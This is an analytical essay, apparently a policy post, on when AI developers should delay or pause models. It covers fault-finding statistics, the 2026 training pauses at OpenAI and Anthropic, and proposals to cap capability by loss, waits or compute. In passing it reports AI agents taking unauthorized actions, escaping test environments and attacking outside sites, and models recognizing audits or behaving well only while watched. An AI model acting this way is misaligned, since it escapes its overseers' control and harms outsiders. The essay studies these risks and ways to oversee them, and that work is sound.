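Counts of reported incidents can't settle the question, because a company that searches harder will report more of them. Mowshowitz makes a related point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed in August, and was surprised mainly that it disclosed them all. It would be better to apply the same search to old and new records, then count serious faults per million actions and assess the harm each did or could have done. If the fault rate fell faster than the combined growth in the number of actions and the harm per fault, premise 4 would be wrong for the kinds of fault the search can find.

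Before releasing a model, a company could also predict how often it will misbehave in particular kinds of real work, and later publish the actual rates. If those rates stayed within a fixed multiple of the predictions, that would support Barak's view that hidden misalignment is limited. If the multiple grew with each model, Hubinger's concern would look more justified. Researchers could test the induction argument by planting faults in a new model's work and measuring what share the previous model finds. A steady or rising share over several generations would suggest that the steps between models are small enough for oversight to keep up.

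Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it could give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unknown. Two teams search the same records separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. If both teams use similar AI models and share blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The second team should work as differently from the first as possible, ideally outside the company. METR's investigation of the four incidents could be a first trial, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

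## When a developer has reason to delay a model in order to study it

A developer that suspects a new model has unknown faults can delay it to look for them. Under Premise 5, developers may have to do this. For a single company, the decision depends on how much harm it expects to prevent by looking, and on how much the delay would reduce its revenue, the benefits to users and its competitiveness.

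### When another week of study pays

Another week of study is worthwhile if the company expects it to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose testers find 8 serious faults in a new model in the first week, then 4, 2 and 1 in the following weeks. Each fault they fix prevents 3 units of harm, and each week of delay causes 5.

| Week | Faults found | Harm prevented | Cost of the week | Net gain | Total gain so far |
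|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 26 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 25 |

The company should stop after three weeks, because the fourth costs more than it saves. In general, it should continue as long as

faults expected next week × harm prevented per fault > cost of a week

Here, that means expecting at least 1.7 faults. The company can't know next week's result, so it has to predict that result from the trend.

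The model still has faults when the study ends. If the number found each week keeps halving, two remain after three weeks (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and together they cause 6 units of harm. The company accepts that harm because searching further would lose more than it saves. If each fix saved 30 units instead of 3, the company should study the model for six weeks, only twice as long, because there would be so few faults left to find.

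### When testers can no longer see the faults

The rule works only if the number of faults testers find is a good guide to the number that remain, which may not be true after the crossover.

Suppose the next model has 64 serious faults, four times as many as the first model's 16, but its work is so advanced that testers can recognize only 4 of them. If they again find half of the remaining recognizable faults each week, they find 2 in the first week and expect to find 1 in the second. A second week isn't worth the delay, so the company stops after one. That leaves 62 faults, with 186 units of harm, even though the first week's results make the new model look four times as safe as the old one.

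Under the rule, another week of the same testing wouldn't be worthwhile, but that isn't a reason to release the model. If a release is worth 100 units, the company should release the first model, which has 6 units of harm left in it, and hold back the second, even though the test results alone would suggest releasing both.

A week of testing that finds no fault is more reassuring if the testers were likely to notice one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a particular serious fault, and a week of testing turns up nothing. The chance that the fault exists falls to 9 percent if the testers would have caught it nine times in ten, but only to 47 percent if they would have caught it one time in ten.

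Wide use can be misleading in the same way. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that behaves well for many months, even after public release, because it can't risk being caught. A clean record would then not be enough evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought this strategy very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

Planting faults in a model can help a company judge how reassuring it is when a week of testing turns up no new problems. If its testers find 18 of 20 planted faults, such a week is fairly good news. If they find only 2, the company should change its methods or limit what the model can do. Waiting longer while the same people run the same tests would achieve little.

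### Four kinds of delay

A company that decides to wait also has to decide what to hold back.

| What the company delays | What it avoids for now | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by outsiders and harm to customers | Anything the model does inside the company |
| All internal use | Harm from the model's work for employees | Harm during training and tests |
| Use in AI R&D only | Faults in research and in the next model's training | Harm from the model's other work |
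| Training | A more capable model, and harm during training | Harm from models that already exist |

Delaying only the public release does little to reduce the risks in premise 4, because those come largely from AI research inside the company. A model that writes training data or runs safety experiments can pass its faults on to later models before any customer has used it. Many of the serious incidents of 2026 also happened during tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, as concluding that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

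Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is an example. Before the model's release, eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* reported that leaked company documents warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks. In April 2026, Anthropic made the model available to only a few customers through a research program. It released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

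Because so few customers had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April risk report did not cover dangers from outside use. But Anthropic's staff had been using the model for research, security work and training other models since before the limited release. The report says the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was assessing. The limited release therefore did a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders, but very little to prevent the model from taking harmful actions while staff used it.

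In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. It didn't expect to use Model 1 widely, even internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives two measures of Model 2's ability. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was ahead by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

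Model 2 isn't clear evidence of caution. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic may have thought releasing it would be too dangerous or would help rivals too much. Whatever the reason, Anthropic kept it from customers while using it for the work where a fault could most easily spread to later models.

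Outsiders may also hear about such a model late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analyzed publicly. The company can keep using the model in the meantime.

A company that delays only a model's release loses sales but keeps the model's help with research. If it also stops using the model for AI R&D, it loses that help too. That loss could be large, since METR estimates that AI has caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Companies therefore have a reason to delay only the release, even though that kind of delay does the least about unknown risk.

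### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has gone further than delaying a release by withdrawing a model that its staff were already using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored it. The model took unauthorized actions that the usual tests had not revealed, so OpenAI withdrew it. The company built new tests from what it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported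 no serious problems in the several weeks since.

OpenAI published that account on July 20. On the same day, it discovered that hundreds of its agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The attack came out of safety testing. OpenAI monitored internal use and its largest training runs most closely, but that monitoring did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools. The careful return to internal use was a sensible way to deal with one model's faults, but it couldn't prevent harm from test runs that OpenAI watched less closely.

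After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and tested how they behaved, because it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. OpenAI was also slowing the release of Astra, a model whose hacking ability it thought might be critical. The security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

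Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It announced the pause around the beginning of September, but the pause was probably already under way in mid-August, when Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI because Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Outsiders evidently can't always tell whether a company is pausing.

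OpenAI's second pause began in September. On September 20, an agent the company was testing on an information-search task reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Kahn quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as saying that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it had made its systems more secure. This pause was broader than the summer one, covering testing and internal use as well as training. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

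OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account on October 23. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost," but gives no figure.

The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced its improved security. During the summer pause, its testers had attacked the research environments to find weaknesses, but they apparently missed one that a model then found, a small example of how the stopping rule can fail. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers in the second round. This is a good response because those models are about as capable as the ones the barriers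 have to contain, though they may share some of the same blind spots.

However, 11 days is a poor guide to how long it takes to study a model. OpenAI spent much of that time repairing its barriers, and a company can test directly whether a barrier holds. Testing whether a model will misbehave in a situation nobody has thought of is much harder, so a delay to study alignment might need to be far longer.

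### Less time for outside testers

A delay does more good if people outside the company can use it to test the model. But in July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks.

In the worked example, three weeks of study found 14 faults. If faults turn up evenly during the first week, testers who get three days find only three or four. Outside testers also have trouble using the days they get, because they often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits. Thorough tests need more and more computing power, and models increasingly notice that they are being tested.

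Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side." A tester who depends on a company for access to its next model may be reluctant to demand another two weeks with this one. Hobbhahn and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. That would give testers more time without necessarily delaying the release, and would cover the period when several of this year's incidents happened.

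### Rivals, defenders and public use

The usual argument against waiting is that rivals won't wait. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has therefore dropped its promise to meet its recommended safety standards regardless of what others do.

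If a company made no progress for 11 days while a rival's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would fall behind by about 7 percent in task length. After three months, the rival's models could finish tasks almost 1.8 times as long. Most leading companies can therefore pause briefly without falling far behind, but a long pause could make a company lose its place at the front.

A rival's progress also weakens some reasons for delay more than others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into computers, keeping an equally capable model off the market prevents little hacking. But if Model 2 had a hidden fault that corrupted safety research, keeping it out of research would prevent that harm whatever OpenAI released. Competition could still justify going ahead, but only if the developer has good reason to think that losing its position would do more harm than the fault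 would.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI R&D or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to rush is greatest. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it did pause this summer.

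Delay can also keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that security researchers said OpenAI had revoked their access under a program meant for trusted defenders. A company can avoid much of this problem by releasing a model in stages, first to people who maintain important software, so that they can find and fix flaws, and later more widely. This helps only if they fix the flaws before the wider release.

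A third argument is that public use reveals faults that laboratories miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, and the public would give the model 10 million tasks a day. A full release would produce about 100 failures on the first day. If the company releases the model to only 1 percent of users, it can expect about one failure a day and has a 95 percent chance of at least one within three days. If it needs three days to notice the problem and withdraw the model, the limited release produces about 3 failures and the full release about 300.

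OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this reply, since a small number of monitored users revealed faults that the company's tests had missed. Staged release works less well if nobody recognizes a failure, or if a single failure could be catastrophic. It also doesn't help with faults that appear only when millions of people or agents use a model at once.

### When to start a delay and when to end it

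A company can commit in advance to conditions that others could check. For each reason to start a delay, it should name a result that would end the delay.

| Reason to delay | Result that would end the delay |
|---|---|
| Testers keep finding serious faults often enough to justify the cost | The number falls, and the testers also find most of the faults that others have planted |
| Testers miss most planted faults | Better methods catch them, or the company limits the model's access so that a missed fault could do little harm |
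| The model does something serious that its tests did not predict | The company can reproduce the behavior, and its fix also works in situations that it didn't use to develop the fix |
| Monitoring does not cover some of the model's work | Monitoring covers that work and catches past incidents when the company replays them |
| A qualified outside reviewer finds that the evidence doesn't support the company's safety claims | The company supplies better evidence and the reviewer accepts it |

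METR has raised an objection of this kind. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. Among other problems, METR found that a survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, so the review does not prove that the model was dangerous, but it would be a reason to delay wider use until the company had better evidence.

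The kind of delay should fit the reason for it. If a developer worries that criminals will misuse a model, it can hold back the public release and continue its internal work. If testers can't tell whether the model's research is sound, the developer should stop relying on the model for AI R&D, though it could still let customers use the model for ordinary tasks. If agents are escaping from their test environments, the developer should pause the runs that expose outsiders to harm.

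Some delays should end even though the company has not found the model safe. If the company has learned nothing from six weeks of study and has no better method to try, a seventh week will probably achieve little. If it delayed the release to keep hackers from using a new capability, and a rival then releases an equally capable model, most of the delay's benefit is gone. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead expires once it no longer believes its lead is significant. In such cases, the company should state that the risk remains and that waiting no longer reduces it, and should keep limiting internal uses that it can't check.

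Companies can also change their conditions under pressure. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a company's risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or otherwise ignore it. Publishing the conditions before testing the model would at least make such a change visible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that this summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing," not just ad hoc slowdowns. A company could partly achieve this on its own by letting an outside evaluator check when a pause starts, which work it covers, and whether the company has met its conditions for resuming.

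## Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed people

A company that delays a model alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. A company may therefore refuse to delay alone but still support a rule that makes every company delay. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules of this kind.

### Why a company may want a rule that binds it

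Suppose two companies, A and B, are equally advanced. If either delays its next model, a disaster that would hurt both becomes less likely, which is worth 4 units to each. The company that delays loses 2 units in sales. If its rival goes ahead, the rival also takes customers worth 5 units from it.

| | B delays | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −3, B gets 9 |
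| A goes ahead | A gets 9, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

Company A is 3 units better off going ahead whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Without a rule, both go ahead and gain nothing, though each would have gained 6 units if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that makes both companies delay gets each of them the 6 units without either having to trust the other.

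The penalty for breaking the law has to be larger than the 3 units a company gains by breaking it, or larger than 12 if inspectors catch only a quarter of violations. The companies also have to believe in the risk. If each delay were worth only 0.5 units to each company, two delays would leave both 1 unit worse off than before, and both would oppose the law.

### From the July letter to OpenAI's proposal

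The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, not an immediate slowdown. In September, Pachocki used *An Alien Mind* to call for companies to slow down voluntarily until there are minimum safety standards that every developer has to meet. Amodei (2026) argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

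On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin reports two principles behind the proposal: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If this limit worked, it would stop development at about the point where premise 3 becomes true.

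Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed people. In the example with two companies, an agreement with no inspector and no penalty wouldn't change what either company does, because each still gains 3 units by breaking it.

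A limit set "relative to people" also needs to specify whether human ability includes what people can do with AI, which grows every year. If it includes assisted work, every improvement in AI raises the limit on AI. If only unaided ability counts, models may already have passed the first limit, because they have surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics.

### Loss and perplexity

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

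loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss is 0.84 and its perplexity is 2.3, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a random choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8. OpenAI publishes the loss as "log-perplexity".

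Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training to predict text, and that other methods mostly make use of intelligence the model already has. Predicting a text is equivalent to compressing it, because a compressor can store likely tokens in fewer bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. To predict the line of code that fixes a fault, a model needs some grasp of what the program does, so better prediction plausibly requires better understanding.

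Loss has practical advantages too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists the ones Pachocki gives. Loss is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities and doesn't reach a maximum as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It can warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage of training.

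*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

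There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to Pachocki's window in two and a half to four months. At the old rate, it would reach the upper end in about a year and a half and the lower end in more than two years.

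These rates come from 13 models and one set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's sudden bend is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the set of code is small.

Comparing losses across companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 120 on a passage, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.75. Dividing by the number of letters instead would make them equal. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy, which seems right, as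 long as both companies use the same text.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

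First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them. Capability is the score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Company | Loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
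| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's explanation that a low loss usually indicates a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. A model that predicts text very well will probably be at least fairly capable after further training, but one that predicts less well may end up more capable. This is a serious defect in a limit based on loss, because the limit has to provide an upper bound on ability.

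Over longer periods, loss falls as the capability score rises. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026, loss fell from 0.279 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 130 to 186.3. So loss can show that a company's models have improved a lot, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar models is more capable.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies can game loss. Companies usually game a benchmark to get a better score, but under a limit they would want a worse one. Kaplan says a developer could change training details so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same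 objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that loss is still harder to game than most other measures, except by deliberate sabotage.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what people want. Kaplan compares four models that entered this later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 on an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

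Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. This seriously weakens the comparison, because if larger models are better at recognizing audits, they could score better without being better aligned. Anthropic's audits had also already failed to warn it about Mythos 5. The argument about incentives is stronger because it assumes only that companies will put their effort where no limit applies.

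A better pretrained model can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too, and he considers unlimited reinforcement learning the greater danger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research and how involved people still are. He also wants each company to host outside evaluators with access to unreleased models. Much of this is compatible with Pachocki's proposal, which would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements." Kaplan's objections are decisive only against a limit based on loss alone.

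### What loss can't show about people

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but loss doesn't measure how a model compares with people. A model with a loss of 0.70 could be worse than the best researchers at choosing experiments, or far better. Asking researchers to predict OpenAI's code token by token wouldn't help, because a good scientist may be bad at that task, so the score would be a poor measure of scientific ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

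A capability index has a similar problem. It scores models on tests and ranks them against each other, and researchers can place people on it only by giving them the same tests. To set a limit relative to people, somebody would have to compare models at several levels of loss or capability with top researchers on real projects, and repeat the comparison as training methods changed.

Existing laws use training compute, which is no better as a measure of capability. According to 机器之心, California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. But most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer operations than that to train. Since June, Anthropic has supported lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more models but still wouldn't measure their capability.

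### Amodei's wait and the caps from the AI Futures Project

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He proposes five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments; testing and auditing; evaluators inside companies with employee-like access; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and pacing the frontier.

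The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan, reports that Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

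In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed stricter rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for running models for outside users and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share.
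3. A lag under which companies may use a model for AI R&D only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

They would start with the simplest option and move toward the later ones, choosing either the second or the third. The figure in the fourth option is only an illustration, but at that level the risk would add up to about 11 percent over a year.

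The proposed waits would have very different effects. If the length of tasks the best models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a wait creates a gap between the newest model and the newest one that is allowed to do AI R&D.

| Wait after training | How much longer the newest model's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 1.1 times |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 1.5 times |
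| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 1.8 times |
| 9 months (Lifland and colleagues) | 5.7 times |

Anthropic's two weeks therefore give it some time for testing but hardly slow the feedback from AI to AI research, while nine months would slow that feedback a great deal. Lifland and colleagues add that a lag would delay when models can sabotage AI research or align their successors to themselves. Their lag applies to every model, whereas Amodei's wait applies only to one that is much stronger than the last. A company could avoid Amodei's wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that was subject to the wait.

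The minimum shares in the second option leave only 5 percent of a company's computing power for improving capabilities. For a company that now spends half, that would be a tenfold cut. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of research depends on the square root of labor times computing power, so the cut would make research about a third as fast. But a tenfold increase in research labor would restore the old pace, and Cotra guesses that AI has already multiplied Anthropic's labor by about ten. A fixed share would therefore slow research less and less as models improved. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

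Any rule about shares also needs a definition of work on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and would mostly ignore activities that use little computing power. Ignoring those activities is risky if AI agents can make important discoveries by thinking instead of running experiments, though thinking also uses computing power.

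Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power to lags, and prefers both to any limit on the models themselves. If companies can't train a model above some level but can continue their research, they will accumulate better methods. Lifting the limit could then cause a sudden jump in what models can do, or a thief could steal the methods and use them at once. A cap on computing power for research would slow the discovery of those methods.

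### Who gains from a shared limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had earlier criticized Amodei's September essay for a different reason. Karpf agrees that competition makes companies careless but doubts that the AI industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

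The choice of rule determines which companies gain. A fixed ceiling hurts the leader, which has to stop while others catch up, whereas an equal wait for everyone preserves its advantage. Anthropic favors a wait, and its released and internal models score above OpenAI's released ones on Anthropic's own index. This is a reason to let someone other than the companies set the rule, though it doesn't show that Amodei's motives are bad. Requirements that apply only to frontier models would burden small companies very little, which weakens Sacks's charge.

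Compliance is a harder problem, because outsiders often can't see the models that matter most for AI R&D. Kaplan's figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in December. Without evaluators inside the company, a regulator might have learned of these models only when Anthropic chose to publish. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to such evaluators. If Google or another frontier developer didn't do the same, the companies that followed the rules would be in the same position as company A when it delays alone.

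A US law limiting AI would not bind Chinese companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the White House may be willing to restrain AI without a deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

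Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Leicht and Lifland can both be right about the lead, since it may be long enough for a 90-day wait but much too short for researchers to learn how to align a superintelligence.

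### Which rules would survive the loss of human judgment

Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even evaluators inside the companies may be unable to tell whether development is safe. Each of these rules depends on a measurement, and some of the measurements would still be possible after people could no longer judge a model's work.

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | If people can't judge the model |
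|---|---|---|
| Limit on loss | How well the model predicts a fixed text | The measurement still works, but nobody can confirm that the safeguards for passing the limit are adequate |
| Limit on a capability score | How well the model does on tests after training | Works until the tests are too easy or nobody can grade harder ones |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | When training ended, and whether the model is much stronger | Still causes a delay, but testers may learn little from it |
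| Nine-month lag | When training ended, and which models do AI R&D | Still slows the feedback between models, unless the older ones are also beyond people's judgment |
| Caps on computing power | What the company's chips are doing | Still slows research, but reviewers may not recognize capabilities work among the published safety results |
| Maximum monthly risk | How likely a catastrophe is | Fails early, because the estimate depends on understanding the model |

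Dates and chips are much easier to check than the quality of an AI's research, so lags and caps are the most durable proposals. But they can't show when it is safe to go faster. That requires evidence about the model, and Stein-Perlman thinks nobody has a way to get strong evidence or is likely to find one soon. Comprehension audits could partly help, because they test whether a company's staff understand the research and don't require the auditors to judge the model.

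The rule for missing evidence may matter more than the choice of measure. If a company may continue until an evaluator finds a problem, development will go on even after evaluators lose the ability to find problems. Development will halt at that point if the company must instead stop until it can show that its safeguards work. Altman and Brockman chose the second rule, which is better for a limit that depends on monitoring. However, it could keep a limit in place for years, while every company that signed had a growing financial reason to accept weaker proof.
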